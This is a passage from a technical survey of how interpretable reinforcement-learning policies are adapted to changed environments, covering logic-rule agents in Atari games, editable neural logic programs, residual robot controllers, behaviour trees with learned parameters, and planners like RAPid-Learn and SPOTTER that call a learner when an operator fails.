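NEXUS makes the agent's goal easier to see, while a reader can use NUDGE to trace why the agent pressed a particular button. If the submarine hits a shark while "fight" is active, the NEXUS rules can show whether fighting was a sensible choice, but not why the fighting network steered into the shark.

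### Removing the sharks and monkeys

Emunds and colleagues removed all the threats from Seaquest and Kangaroo and tested the agents without retraining them. Removing enemies also removes the points for defeating them, so progress towards the goal is a fairer measure than the game scores they report. Progress is the number of divers collected in Seaquest and how far the agent climbs towards the top platform in Kangaroo. In the table, "neural NEXUS" has the same kinds of skills as NEXUS but chooses between them without rules, and PQN is an ordinary neural agent.

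| Agent | Seaquest divers, original | Seaquest divers, no threats | Kangaroo completion, original | Kangaroo completion, no threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS, symbolic | 12.4 | 41.0 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 10.8 | 15.3 | 86% | 72% |
| NEXUS, neural | 9.2 | 6.7 | 71% | 59% |
| PQN | 4.8 | 4.0 | 47% | 41% |
| NUDGE | 4.1 | 7.3 | 110% | 102% |
| BlendRL | 15.8 | 55.6 | 102% | 118% |

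(Values above 100% presumably mean that some agents went on to the next level.)

The symbolic rules work very well in the altered Seaquest. The game has no enemies, so the "enemy is close" rule never applies and the agent rescues divers whenever there are any. The neuro-symbolic form improved much less, probably because fighting is always available and its Q-function had learned to assign it a high value. Neural NEXUS and PQN both scored zero game points, although they still picked up some divers.

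In Kangaroo the order is reversed. The symbolic form fell from 84% to 52%, while the neuro-symbolic form fell from 86% to 72%. With only six training runs and large differences between them, the smaller drop could be due to chance, but the larger one is less likely to be. Emunds and colleagues don't explain the larger drop. With no monkeys, the rules should choose between climbing and collecting fruit, which seems sensible. One possible cause is that the climbing network was never trained on a level without monkeys. If so, the fault would be in the climbing skill, and editing the rules wouldn't fix it.

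NUDGE and BlendRL did better than both forms of NEXUS in the altered Kangaroo. Emunds and colleagues attribute this to the detailed logic people wrote for these two systems. But such logic doesn't guarantee good performance. NUDGE averaged only 47 points in the original Seaquest, while symbolic NEXUS averaged 2,229. BlendRL's results in the altered Seaquest also varied widely, with an average of 55.6 divers and a standard deviation of 43.

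SCoBots had the smallest overall loss in the study by Blüml and colleagues, but scored zero in both games once the threats were gone. A method with a small average loss can therefore still fail completely on particular changes.

### A network that becomes a logic program

NUDGE's repair for 3Fishes changed a single predicate. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) supports larger edits. It trains a network that people can convert into a logic program, edit, and convert back.

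This is possible because the network has the same structure as a set of rules. Its first layer consists of "and" nodes and its second of "or" nodes. Each node computes

y = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + β)

where each input x runs from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and tanh squeezes the result into the same range. For an "and" node, β is the largest absolute weight minus the sum of all the absolute weights. An "or" node uses the same number with the opposite sign.

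With two inputs and weights of 6, β is −6 for an "and" node. If both inputs are true, the sum is 12 − 6 = 6, and tanh(6) is almost exactly 1. If only one is true, the sum is 0 − 6 = −6, which gives almost −1. An "or" node with the same weights has a β of 6, so one true input is enough to give almost 1.

During training, the weights can take any value, so ordinary reinforcement learning works. Afterwards, the researchers delete connections that don't affect the agent's behaviour and round the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6. They can then read each node as a logical rule.

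They tested editing in a corridor with three closed doors. The agent sees a 3×3 area in front of it and can turn left, turn right, move forward or toggle a door. A second network, the encoder, converts this view into predicates that it learns during training. One run produced these rules:

- Turn right if a₅ and a₈ are true.
- Move forward if a₂ is true.
- Toggle if a₃ is true.

The researchers then worked out what the learned predicates could mean. a₃ is true if there is a closed door one step ahead, and a₂ is true if there is a wall in the top right corner of the view. a₅ is true if the agent isn't in an open doorway and there is no closed door one step ahead. a₈ is true if the agent can't see the square two steps ahead.

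### Changing the goal

In the original task, the agent finishes by moving onto the goal. Baugh and colleagues created one version where it must toggle the goal from the square in front, and another where it must stand on the goal and toggle. They edited the program by hand for each version.

| Action | Original program | Toggle from in front | Toggle while standing on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
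| Turn right | a₅ and a₈ | a₅ and a₈ | a₅, a₈ and a₁₁ |
| Move forward | a₂ | a₂ and not a₁ | a₂ |
| Toggle | a₃ | a₃, or a₁ and a₁₂ and not a₃ | a₃, or none of a₂, a₃ and a₁₁ |

In the middle column, a₁ stops the agent from moving onto the goal. It must be true in front of the goal and false wherever the agent still has to move forward. The extra toggle rule then applies in front of the goal.

Both edited programs finished in the fewest possible steps without retraining. The researchers also converted them back into networks, which worked too and ran much faster. An ordinary neural policy trained on the original task couldn't finish either version within the step limit, but the researchers didn't measure how much retraining it would have needed.

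The edits depended on a₁, a₁₁ and a₁₂, predicates that the encoder already produced but the original program hadn't used. If the encoder had learned only the four predicates in the original program, the agent might have been unable to recognise the goal, and someone would have had to retrain the encoder.

The edited programs also keep a shortcut from the original, which is to check for a wall in the far right corner before moving forward instead of checking for a clear path. This probably works because a closed door hides that corner, so the agent sees the wall only when no door is in the way. In a wide room without that wall, the agent wouldn't move forward. As with SYMPOL's wall-following tree, a person can find this weakness by reading the policy.

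### When the extraction fails

In six of the corridor experiment's 32 training runs, the agent didn't learn to finish the task. The researchers extracted working programs from 25 of the other 26, so about three-quarters of all runs produced an editable policy.

The last run failed when the researchers rounded its weights. In one situation, the "or" node for the third action had inputs of −0.51, 0.92 and −0.78, with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. Adding its β of 2.05 to the weighted sum of the inputs gave about −1.29, so the node was false. After rounding, the inputs became −1, 1 and −1, every weight became 6, and β became 12. The total was now 6, which made the node true. The node for the first action was also true, so the program recommended two actions at once. The second input had been too weak to matter on its own, but rounding made it as important as the others.

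The method had more trouble with harder tasks. In blackjack, the extracted program won 40.8% of games, compared with 42.2% for the network. For Taxi, Baugh and colleagues couldn't find settings that trained the network directly, so they distilled it from an ordinary neural policy. The processed policy failed to finish from an average of about 3 of the 300 possible starting positions. Taxi combines the positions of the taxi, passenger and destination into a single number, so moving the taxi by one square can change that number by 20 or 100. Short rules about such a number are hard to write, and the researchers suggest that this made extraction errors more likely.

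### Editing a decision tree

People can also edit trees by hand. INTERPRETER, which copies networks into oblique trees, writes the trees out as programs. Editing some of these programs corrected Atari agents that had learned to score points in unintended ways. Like the test added to VIPER's Pong tree, these edits fixed faults left over from training and didn't adapt the policy to a new game.

A SCoBots tree for Pong, which Emunds and colleagues print in full, shows why this kind of edit can be difficult. Five of its roughly 30 tests use the opponent's position or movement, and an editor would have to deal with all five to remove the Pong shortcut. One is easy to delete because both of its branches lead to the same action. For each of the others, the editor has to choose which branch to keep or find a replacement test that uses the ball. The tests further down may also stop making sense, because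 the algorithm fitted them to the old split.

In 3Fishes, by contrast, the new predicate had the same role as the old one, so the rest of the policy could stay as it was. None of these studies measures how long the edits took or how often people got them wrong.

### Missing objects and missing predicates

These rules all depend on accurate information about the objects. The NEXUS experiments took the positions directly from the game, and Delfosse and colleagues used software that extracts objects from Atari games. This makes the rules look more robust to visual changes than a complete system might be. If a detector had learned to recognise sharks by their colour, recolouring them could remove them from the list of objects, and "enemy is close" would then be false even with a shark beside the submarine.

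Emunds and colleagues tested NEXUS with imperfect detection. They made the system miss 10% of detections, keeping the object's previous position each time, and added random errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. When these errors appeared only after training, every agent did much worse in Seaquest, although both rule-based forms of NEXUS still rescued a fairly large number of divers. When the agents also trained with the errors, NEXUS performed only slightly worse.

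In Kangaroo, all the agents improved when the errors appeared only after training. The researchers suggest that errors encouraged exploration during training, but that can't explain an improvement in agents that trained without them. The errors may have helped stuck agents move again.

A predicate with a sensible name can also have a faulty definition. A language model wrote the first drafts of the NEXUS rules and rewards from the game manuals, and the researchers corrected them. One draft for Seaquest calculated the number of rescued divers as six minus the number of divers on the screen. With no divers on the screen, it would have counted six aboard the submarine and sent it to the surface. In the final version, the reward for rescuing divers uses the game's own counter.

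Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that NUDGE is limited by the predicates it has. To eat striped fish in 3Fishes, for example, the agent would need a new predicate for stripes and an object detector that reports them. Neural DNF-MT can learn new predicates, but people have to work out what they mean, and a definition that fits the old environment may not fit the new one.

NEXUS also has no way to detect that its rules need revision. Emunds and colleagues suggest that future versions could use a causal model of the game to detect this and then prompt a language model for new rules. Monitoring for falling scores would have missed the change in the altered Seaquest, where the symbolic agent's average score rose from 2,229 to 9,417. Counting how often each rule applies would have caught it, because "enemy is close" would have stopped applying. But counting could miss a change that made sharks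 swim faster. The rule would still apply whenever a shark came within 40 pixels, but the agent might then have too little time to react.

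## Robot controllers with a learned correction

The repairs to the logic policies changed their rules, but robotics engineers often prefer to keep a controller's readable structure unchanged because they have already tested it. Some add a neural network that corrects the controller's output, and others adjust a few numbers inside a fixed plan. A third approach freezes the neural network and adapts a short formula that a person can read.

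### Adding a correction to a written formula

Two groups independently published the first of these ideas in December 2018: Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, and Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*. The robot's action is

a = u(s) + f(s)

where u is a hand-written controller and f is a neural network that learns a correction, or residual. PROPEL discarded its learned correction after each round, but here the network stays in control alongside u.

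The learning algorithm treats u as part of the environment. It picks a correction, the robot adds this to u's output and carries out the result, and the reward measures how well that worked. Because the algorithm adjusts only f, the hand-written part can contain if–then statements or anything else that ordinary training couldn't improve. Silver and colleagues initially set the weights in the network's last layer to zero, so f(s) starts at 0 everywhere and the robot begins with exactly the behaviour its engineers wrote.

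### An arm with a heavier load

Suppose a robot has to hold its forearm horizontal with a 2 kg load in the gripper, half a metre from the elbow. Ignoring the weight of the arm itself, gravity pulls on the elbow with a torque of 2 × 9.81 × 0.5, or about 9.8 newton-metres (N·m). An engineer writes

u = 9.8 + 40 × (target angle − actual angle)

with angles in radians. The first term holds up the load and the second corrects any error. If the load rises to 3 kg, the elbow needs 14.7 N·m. With u alone, the arm sags until the second term supplies the missing 4.9, which happens about 7 degrees below the target. A learned correction of 4.9 brings it back up.

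The table shows the torque that holds the arm at the target for different loads.

| Load | Torque needed (N·m) | Written part u | Learned part f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0 |
| 3 kg | 14.7 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| 6 kg | 29.4 | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| None | 0 | 9.8 | −9.8 |

The formula for u is equally easy to read in every row, but it becomes less and less informative about the action. u accounts for two-thirds of the torque at 3 kg and one-third at 6 kg. With an empty gripper, a reader going by u alone would expect the motor to push upwards when it isn't pushing at all. In Silver and colleagues' account of learning, f is a small correction if u is nearly right, but if u is poor, its outputs are only "hints" that guide exploration.

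An engineer could limit f to keep u informative. With a limit of 3 N·m, a reader would know the torque to within 3 N·m, but the arm would sag nearly 3 degrees under the 3 kg load. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) describes a similar trade-off in earlier work. Letting the learner change the hand-written controller's parameters weakens any safety guarantees it provides. Restricting the learner to a linear correction protects those guarantees but limits how good the final policy can be.

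The correction may also be wrong for the next load. If f has settled at 4.9 and the load returns to 2 kg, the arm rises about 7 degrees too high. Unless one of f's inputs indicates the load, the network has to learn again. Instead of adding a learned correction, an engineer who knows that the load has changed from 2 kg to 3 kg could replace the 2 in the original calculation with a 3. This would need no training and keep the whole controller readable.

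### Slippery cubes and tilted blocks

Silver and colleagues tested a change much like our wet road. They wrote a controller for a simulated robot that pushes a cube to a target, then cut the cube's friction coefficient from 1.0 to 0.18. The controller's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about 45%, mostly because it pushed too hard and the cube slid off the table. With a learned correction, the success rate recovered to nearly 100% after roughly a million simulated steps, or 20,000 attempts. A network that learned from scratch took about as long to reach that rate, so the main benefit of keeping the old controller was better performance during training.

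The learned correction helped more on harder tasks. When the robot had to drag a cube with a hook and its position readings were noisy, the written controller succeeded about 15% of the time on its own and about 80% with the correction, while learning from scratch made no progress.

Training can make the robot temporarily worse, even though f starts at zero. The critic's estimates are inaccurate at first and can push f in the wrong direction. Silver and colleagues therefore trained the critic alone initially, but the success rate still dipped early in training. A dip does little harm in a simulator, but a factory would have to plan for it.

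Johannink and colleagues trained their controller on a physical arm that had to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. A hand-written controller steered the gripper to the gap, and a network learned to handle contact between the blocks by nudging them into place, which is difficult to program by hand. When the standing blocks were straight, the arm succeeded in 20 of 20 trials with or without the learned correction. When they could be tilted by 20 degrees, the hand-written controller succeeded in 2 of 20 trials and the corrected one in 15 of 20. Training took about 8,000 samples, or three hours. The system also depended on a carefully built camera setup to measure the blocks' positions and angles, so moving the robot to a new scene would take human work as well as training.

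In these experiments, the readable part is the controller u that the engineers wrote, but the method doesn't require u to be readable. *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) replaces the written controller with a network that imitates demonstrations, so both the controller and the correction are neural networks.

### How a behaviour tree runs

In the residual arrangement, the readable part is a formula for a single movement. Robots with several steps to complete often use a behaviour tree. This one puts a box on a shelf:

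- Fallback
  - Condition: the box is on the shelf
  - Sequence
    - Fallback
      - Condition: the gripper is holding the box
      - Action: pick up the box
    - Action: move to the shelf
    - Action: release the box

The robot runs through the tree from the top many times a second, and each pass is called a "tick". Every node returns success, failure or "still running". A condition node checks a predicate, and an action node sends commands to the motors. A sequence node runs its children in order and stops at the first one that fails or is still running. A fallback node also runs its children in order, but stops at the first one that succeeds or is still running, so later children act as backups.

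If the box slips out of the gripper on the way to the shelf, the condition "the gripper is holding the box" is false at the next tick, and the robot picks the box up again. The tree handles this without any update, but only because someone wrote that branch in advance. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 studies of behaviour trees and draws on a survey and interviews with specialists. It concludes that ordinary behaviour trees aren't enough when a robot has to restructure its plan during use, reason about uncertainty or reinterpret its mission. None of the many proposed extensions covers every need.

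### Learning the numbers inside a fixed tree

If a shelf moves up by 5 cm, the steps in a robot's behavior tree are still correct and only the target of one movement is wrong. In *On the Fly Adaptation of Behavior Tree-Based Policies through Reinforcement Learning*, Iannotta, Stork and colleagues (2025) train a network to choose such targets while the tree and its conditions stay fixed.

In their simulated task, an arm has to move around an obstacle whose height, width and position vary. The tree has four action nodes, each of which moves the arm in a straight line. The last one always ends at the goal, and the other three have adjustable targets with two coordinates each, or six numbers in total. Whenever one of these three nodes starts, the network receives the obstacle's measurements, the arm's position and the node's number, and returns how far to move horizontally and vertically. It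 therefore chooses two numbers at a time and gets a reward after each movement. Choosing all six at the start would give it more possibilities to search and only one reward per attempt to learn from.

The network learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy and a critic on stored experience. The researchers compared the system with three alternatives:

- SAC without a tree, which has to choose every small movement itself.
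- Bayesian optimization of the numbers in the tree.
- A version of their own system that chooses all the targets at the start.

They trained on sets of 1 to 30 obstacles, and the time to converge didn't depend on the size of the set. An earlier method, in *Learning to Adapt the Parameters of Behavior Trees and Motion Generators (BTMGs)* (2023), also keeps the structure fixed and predicts suitable parameter values for new situations. But Iannotta and colleagues point out that it first requires solving a separate optimization problem for each training example.

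They also trained a physical Franka Emika Panda arm to pivot boxes. Training took 160 steps, or about an hour. Each step is a complete movement, which helps explain why the arm needed far fewer steps than the million for the slippery cube.

Despite the title, these experiments mostly measure robustness, because the network doesn't learn during the tests. In the simulated tests, it receives the exact measurements of each new obstacle, and the 20 new obstacles come from the same ranges as the training ones. The system adjusts its movements to each obstacle by applying a mapping it has already learned. An obstacle outside those ranges, or a change that the measurements don't include, such as a slippery gripper, would probably require more training.

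In *Learning of Parameters in Behavior Trees for Movement Skills*, Mayr, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2021) also measured robustness. They tuned a behavior tree's parameters in simulation and then used the tree on a physical KUKA arm without further training.

Adjustable targets are easier to understand than a learned correction. A person can understand "Move 20 cm right and 10 cm up" without knowing how the network chose it, and a person or a program could check that the path is clear before the arm moves. A torque correction of 4.9 N·m is harder to judge, and f can change it many times during one movement.

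### When every step works and the task fails

Researchers can also put more of the learning inside the tree. *A Framework for Constrained and Adaptive Behavior-Based Agents* (2015) introduced learning nodes for behaviour trees, including one that learns which of its children to run. The children stay fixed, so a reader still knows everything the node could do, but not which child it will run next. Another kind of learning node chooses actions directly, much like the skill networks beneath NEXUS's rules.

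*Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) points out that even when the order of steps is fixed, training each controller to reach its own goal doesn't guarantee that the whole tree will finish the task. In our box example, the "move to the shelf" controller might learn to swing the arm so fast that the box often slips out. The tree would then send the robot back to pick it up, and the two steps could alternate indefinitely, even though each controller would look fine when tested separately. To prevent this, the paper adds progress constraints to the controllers' training.

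*Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees* (2018) keeps a conventional controller available alongside the neural one, and the surrounding behavior tree switches between them. The guarantees come from this structure, so the network doesn't need its own.

### A frozen network with an adaptive controller

The reverse arrangement keeps the neural policy fixed and adapts a written formula. In the tutorial *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints. They trained a policy with SAC, froze it, and then halved the damping in every joint. The policy then performed much worse because its commands were too strong for the looser joints.

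The researchers reasoned that the gait itself was still right. The joints should still pass through the same angles, and only the torque needed to reach them had changed. In their system, the network therefore outputs a desired angle r for each joint, and a small controller turns it into a motor command:

command = k₁r + k₂θ + k₃v

where θ is the joint's angle, v is its speed, and the k's are adjustable numbers called gains. They start with k₁ = 1, k₂ = −1 and k₃ = 0, so the command is simply the desired angle minus the actual one. The last gain acts like friction. If a joint's damping falls from 0.4 to 0.2, setting k₃ to −0.2 slows the joint by the missing amount.

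To find the right gain without knowing the new damping, they use model-reference adaptive control, a method with roots in the 1960s. It works as follows:

1. While the robot still runs well, record 200,000 steps and fit a simple linear model that predicts each joint's next angle and speed. This is the reference model.
2. At every later step, compare the joint's actual angle and speed with the prediction. The difference is the error e.
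3. Change the gain according to the update law k₃ ← k₃ − g × v × (BᵀPe), where g is a small step size.

B describes how a command affects the angle and speed, and P is a table of weights, so BᵀPe is a weighted sum of the errors in angle and speed. Suppose the joint turns forwards at v = 2, faster than the model predicted, and the weighted error is 0.5. With g = 0.01, the gain falls by 0.01 and the controller brakes slightly more. If the joint turns backwards too fast, v and the weighted error are both negative, so their product is positive and the gain falls again. Once the joint moves as predicted, the error is zero and the gain stops changing.

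The law comes from a stability argument. Engineers define a quantity as the squared tracking error, weighted by P, plus the squared difference between the gain and its ideal value, divided by g. They choose the update so that the unknown ideal value cancels from this quantity's rate of change. The rate is then approximately −eᵀQe, which is negative whenever there is an error, so the error should shrink. In discrete time, this holds only if the step size is small enough.

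On Half-Cheetah, the adaptive controller restored the joints' original behaviour well enough for the frozen policy to run effectively again. A version with fixed gains did only slightly better than the policy alone. Vernade and colleagues show these results in a graph but don't give figures for the return or the recovery time.

The test suited the method in that the researchers knew only the damping would change and let only k₃ adapt. Adapting k₃ alone couldn't compensate for a heavier leg, which would change how strongly the joint responds to every command. The researchers also had to modify the standard method because a linear model can't represent how the feet hit the ground. They reset the reference model to the robot's actual state at every step, used a tiny step size and limited how much the gain could change. With these changes, the stability guarantee no longer applies.

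Vernade and colleagues note that one could instead continue training the SAC policy. They don't compare the two approaches, so the experiment shows that adapting the formula can work, but not that it recovers faster than continued training. Continued training could also find a new gait, whereas the adaptive controller can only restore the conditions that suited the old one.

Anuradha Annaswamy's group had proposed a similar combination several years earlier. In *MRAC-RL* (2020), the trained policy controls only a simulated copy of the system, and an adaptive controller makes the real system follow the copy. In *Online Policies for Real-Time Control Using MRAC-RL* (2021), Guha and Annaswamy proved the method stable for a class of nonlinear systems and tested it on a simulated quadrotor landing.

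With this arrangement, an engineer can read the adaptation but not the policy. The six gains show how each joint's controller is compensating, but the gait is still encoded in the network. The method guarantees at most that the tracking error shrinks, so the gains may settle at values that work for the current movements but don't match the true damping. This can happen when a joint barely moves, because it then provides almost no information about its friction.

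### What the fixed part can't absorb

A fixed structure leaves much less to learn, with six coordinates for the obstacle task and one gain per joint for the runner. Fixing the structure also preserves earlier checks. If engineers have verified that the robot never releases the box before reaching the shelf, that order still holds after a target changes, although a bad target could still put the shelf position in the wrong place. A learned correction preserves less, because the sum u + f can differ from u in any state. Neither arrangement blocks unsafe actions, as a shield would.

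The price is that some changes fall outside whatever is adjustable. The table applies this to the box-moving robot.

| Change | What has to change | Can a fixed structure absorb it? |
|---|---|---|
| The box is heavier | The motor torque | Yes, with a learned correction or adaptive gains, if the motors are strong enough |
| The shelf is 5 cm higher | The target of one movement | Yes, with adjustable targets |
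| The box is too light to trigger the grip sensor | The threshold in a condition | No, if only the actions are adjustable |
| A door now covers the shelf | The list of steps | No, because the tree has no step for opening it |
| Some boxes are fragile | The conditions and the steps | No, because no predicate tells them apart |

The third change needs only a new number, but Iannotta and colleagues' method couldn't supply it because it adjusts only the action nodes. Even with better targets, the robot would keep trying to pick up a box it was already holding. *Adaptable Recovery Behaviors in Robotics* (2024) handles somewhat more changes by preparing recovery behaviours for expected failures and tuning their parameters with reinforcement learning. An unexpected door would still require a new step, which a person or a planner has to add.

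Learning can also hide the need for such a repair. If the door is light, a learned correction might force it open by pushing harder, and the robot would keep delivering boxes even though the tree no longer described how. Engineers could watch for this by recording the size of f, or by checking whether an adaptive gain has stayed at its limit. A large correction shows that the written part no longer explains what the robot is doing, although it doesn't identify the missing step.

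## Planners that call a learner when a plan fails

The box-moving robot couldn't reach a shelf behind a door because nobody had written a step for opening the door. A symbolic planner works out the order of steps, so it can rearrange them when conditions change, but it still gets stuck if a step is missing or stops working. Researchers, mostly at Tufts University, have built systems in which a reinforcement learner then takes over until it finds a way past the obstacle, and the planner resumes.

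### Operators and plans

A planner needs a written description of each action, called an operator. Its preconditions must hold before the action, and its effects should hold afterwards. Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022), in *RAPid-Learn*, use a grid world inspired by Minecraft in which the agent has to make a pogo stick. These are the main operators:

| Operator | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
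| Break | Facing a tree | 1 more log, 1 fewer tree |
| Craft planks | 1 log | 4 more planks, 1 fewer log |
| Craft sticks | 2 planks | 4 more sticks, 2 fewer planks |
| Craft tree tap | Facing the crafting table, 4 planks, 1 stick | 1 more tree tap, 5 fewer planks, 1 fewer stick |
| Extract rubber | Facing a tree, holding a tree tap | 1 more rubber |
| Craft pogo stick | Facing the crafting table, 2 planks, 4 sticks, 1 rubber | 1 more pogo stick |

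(The mismatch between four and five planks is in the original file.)

A plan is a chain of operators in which each one's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the last one achieves the goal. An agent that starts with nothing could use this plan:

1. Approach and break three trees, which gives 3 logs.
2. Craft planks three times, which gives 12 planks.
3. Craft sticks twice, which leaves 8 planks and 8 sticks.
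4. Go to the crafting table and make a tree tap, which leaves 3 planks and 7 sticks.
5. Go to another tree, select the tap and extract rubber.
6. Return to the table and make the pogo stick.

Each operator also has an executor, the code or policy that carries it out. A person can check the plan without looking at the executors, as in the arithmetic above.

Now suppose that trees break only if the agent is holding an axe, and an axe is lying somewhere in the arena. The agent faces a tree and tries to break it, but gets no logs. Planning again doesn't help, because the written description of "break" hasn't changed and every plan needs wood.

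### How RAPid-Learn gets past the failure

RAPid-Learn works as follows:

1. Make a plan and carry it out, checking after each operator whether its effects have appeared.
2. If they haven't, look for a stored executor that got past the same failure before, and run it.
3. If there is none, define a learning problem. The learner succeeds if it produces the effects of the failed operator, or those of a later operator that depended on it, and the planner can still find a plan from there to the final goal.
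4. Run practice episodes. In each one, the agent follows the plan up to the failed operator, and then a small neural network chooses the actions.
5. When the network succeeds reliably, store it as a new executor for the failed operator.
6. Continue with a plan from the state the executor has reached.

The broad definition of success in step 3 matters in one test, where breaking trees no longer works but a new action scrapes four planks directly off a tree. A learner that had to produce a log would never succeed in this test. Planks also count as success because they are the effect of the next operator in the plan.

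The learner gets a reward of 1,000 for success and −1 for every other step. If it produces the right effects but no plan to the goal remains, it gets −350 and the episode ends. This could happen if it turned so much wood into sticks that it could no longer make a pogo stick. An episode lasts at most 300 steps, so, ignoring discounting, such a dead end lowers the total reward more than running out of time does.

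The symbolic knowledge also guides exploration. In up to 30% of episodes, the planner first takes the agent to a new object, such as the axe. When the agent explores, RAPid-Learn also favours new actions and the failed operator. One version halves the probability of every other action and adds the probability it removes to the favoured ones. If the favoured actions had a combined probability of 20%, they would now have 60%. Another version gives a bonus to the favoured actions that the agent has tried least.

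### How quickly it recovers

Goel and colleagues compared RAPid-Learn with two neural agents that had first learned the original task. Actor-critic transfer carried over the old policy and value function, and policy reuse carried over only the policy. The table shows the number of steps until learning settled, averaged over ten runs, with the success rate afterwards in brackets. "Guided" is the version with the bonus for less-tried actions.

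| Change | RAPid-Learn, guided | RAPid-Learn, unguided | Actor-critic transfer | Policy reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber comes only from a new kind of tree, with the tap placed in front of it | 28,500 (95%) | 37,300 (91%) | Did not settle | Did not settle |
| The agent must use an axe and put out a fire at the crafting table, and already has the axe and water | 4,020 (97%) | 6,930 (98%) | 176,000 (93%) | 808,000 (92%) |
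| The agent must find and use an axe | 2,350 (95%) | 1,490 (84%) | 98,000 (90%) | 557,000 (92%) |
| The agent must find water and put out a fire at the crafting table | 8,610 (98%) | 5,120 (98%) | 167,000 (90%) | 790,000 (94%) |
| The agent must scrape planks off trees | 6,820 (86%) | 1,720 (96%) | 68,600 (93%) | 193,000 (94%) |

Even the unguided version needed 25 to 66 times fewer steps than actor-critic transfer on the four changes that both could handle. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the plan, which leaves only one step of the task to learn. Guidance helped with the first two changes, but this form of it slowed learning on the other three. Guidance may matter more when exploration is harder, since the unguided version failed to learn the harder fire task when the researchers removed the ready-made "approach" actions.

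The comparison favours RAPid-Learn because its planner had a full written description of the original task, while the neural agents had to fit any change into a policy for the whole task. RAPid-Learn also received some information about the changes, namely the new objects and actions. These included a ready-made action for walking to the axe, so it had to discover the axe's use but not its existence. Recovery was incomplete, with success rates of 84% to 99% after the changes, compared with 100% for the planner before them.

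### Inventing an operator

RAPid-Learn grew out of *SPOTTER*, a system that adds new operators to the planner's description of the world. Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues (2020) tested it on a puzzle with two rooms and a locked door. The agent has to fetch a key and open the door, but a ball is in the way. The planner's operators refer to objects but not to their exact positions, so none of them can represent moving the ball to a square where it doesn't block the door.

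When it finds no plan, SPOTTER lets the agent explore and keeps checking whether the planner could reach the goal from the current state. Eventually the agent happens to move the ball aside, and the planner finds a plan: go to the key, pick it up, go to the door and use the key. SPOTTER then turns this lucky event into an operator:

1. It works backwards through the plan to find the facts each stage needs. At the start, for instance, the agent's hands must be free and the door must not be blocked. These facts become the effects of a possible new operator.
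2. It trains a separate learner to bring about each set of facts, using Q-learning, which stores the values in a table.
3. It looks for preconditions under which the learner does well. It begins with situations the planner can already reach, and drops facts that differ between situations where the learner succeeds.
4. It accepts a set of preconditions if the average value of all matching states is above 0.9. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, this means reaching the target in roughly 11 steps.

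SPOTTER ran for 20,000 episodes on this puzzle. The agents that used only Q-learning took 800,000 to a million episodes to converge, even when they had the same ready-made actions as the planner. They eventually earned more reward than SPOTTER, however. In the next puzzle, the goal was to reach a square in the far room instead of opening the door. SPOTTER used the new operator in a plan without further learning.

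The learned policy is less general than the operator's description suggests. Sarathy and colleagues note that the policy would fail if the door moved by one square, because the table has no values for the new positions. The planner would still list the operator as available whenever its preconditions held.

The operator is also hard to read. One in the paper's supplement has about 145 preconditions. In essence, the agent starts with the key in hand and ends beside the ball, with the key put down and the door clear. But most of the preconditions specify which of about 60 numbered objects are in the same room as the agent and which ones it isn't facing.

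Descriptions become shorter with more training. In a separate run, one learner generated 9,049 different sets of preconditions in 29,500 episodes, and later sets made nearly all the earlier ones redundant because they required fewer facts. An operator available sooner is therefore likely to be harder to read.

### Planning with guesses

SPOTTER's agent gets no feedback on its progress until it happens to move the ball. In *Curiosity-Driven Imagination*, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz (2025) try to provide more frequent feedback by planning with operators that the agent has only guessed.

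The agent drafts an operator whenever it sees the symbolic state change, and replaces the particular object with a variable. After picking up an apple, for example, it can plan to pick up an orange for the first time. The agent excludes from the draft operator the case that has just failed. If a robot can't reach the table because a door is closed, the operator covers every location except the table until a successful attempt shows that the door must be open.

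The planner uses these drafts to make a possible plan, such as turning on the light, picking up an object and putting it down. The system converts the plan into a reward machine, which rewards the learner for reaching each step in order. If the average reward stops improving, the system raises the cost of the operators in that plan by 5%, so the planner eventually tries a different plan.

Between these steps, the learner gets a curiosity reward equal to the squared error of a neural network's prediction of the next state. This encourages the agent to explore where the network still predicts poorly.

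Lorang and colleagues tested the system on a simulated robot arm that puts a can into a bin. They introduced five changes, one at a time. For one change, a locked door blocked the bin, and the arm had to move close to a proximity sensor to unlock the door before pushing it open. Training stopped at an 80% success rate or after 500,000 steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning never succeeded after any of the changes. The new system had the highest final success rate for all five changes and was the fastest for four. HyGOAL, an earlier system from the same group, was faster with the locked door, possibly because the new system can't plan for a rare event until it has encountered one. Overall, the new system converged 20% faster than HyGOAL, but part of this speedup came from less computation, so it doesn't mean 20% fewer interactions.

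Removing either the reward machine or the curiosity reward made the results worse. In the test with the lights off, for example, one sensor gave constant readings until the arm turned the light on. Everything then became surprising, and with only the curiosity reward, the arm explored too much.

Adaptation still took tens of thousands of steps, and the list of draft operators kept growing, which slowed planning. The agent also doesn't systematically test its guesses. A draft based on an apple may not work for an orange, and the system may detect this only when training towards that plan stops making progress.

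### What a failed operator reveals

Failures are easier to locate in a plan than in a rule list because each operator includes a prediction. The braking rule specified an action but not how far the car would travel before it stopped, so a late stop could have several causes. The "Break" operator predicts one more log, so comparing that prediction with the actual number of logs shows both that the plan failed and which operator failed.

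But the operator that fails isn't always the one that needs repair. Suppose tree taps now crack the first time the agent uses them. "Craft tree tap" still has its expected effect, so the plan doesn't fail until "extract rubber". RAPid-Learn would start its search there, after the agent had already used the wood for the tap.

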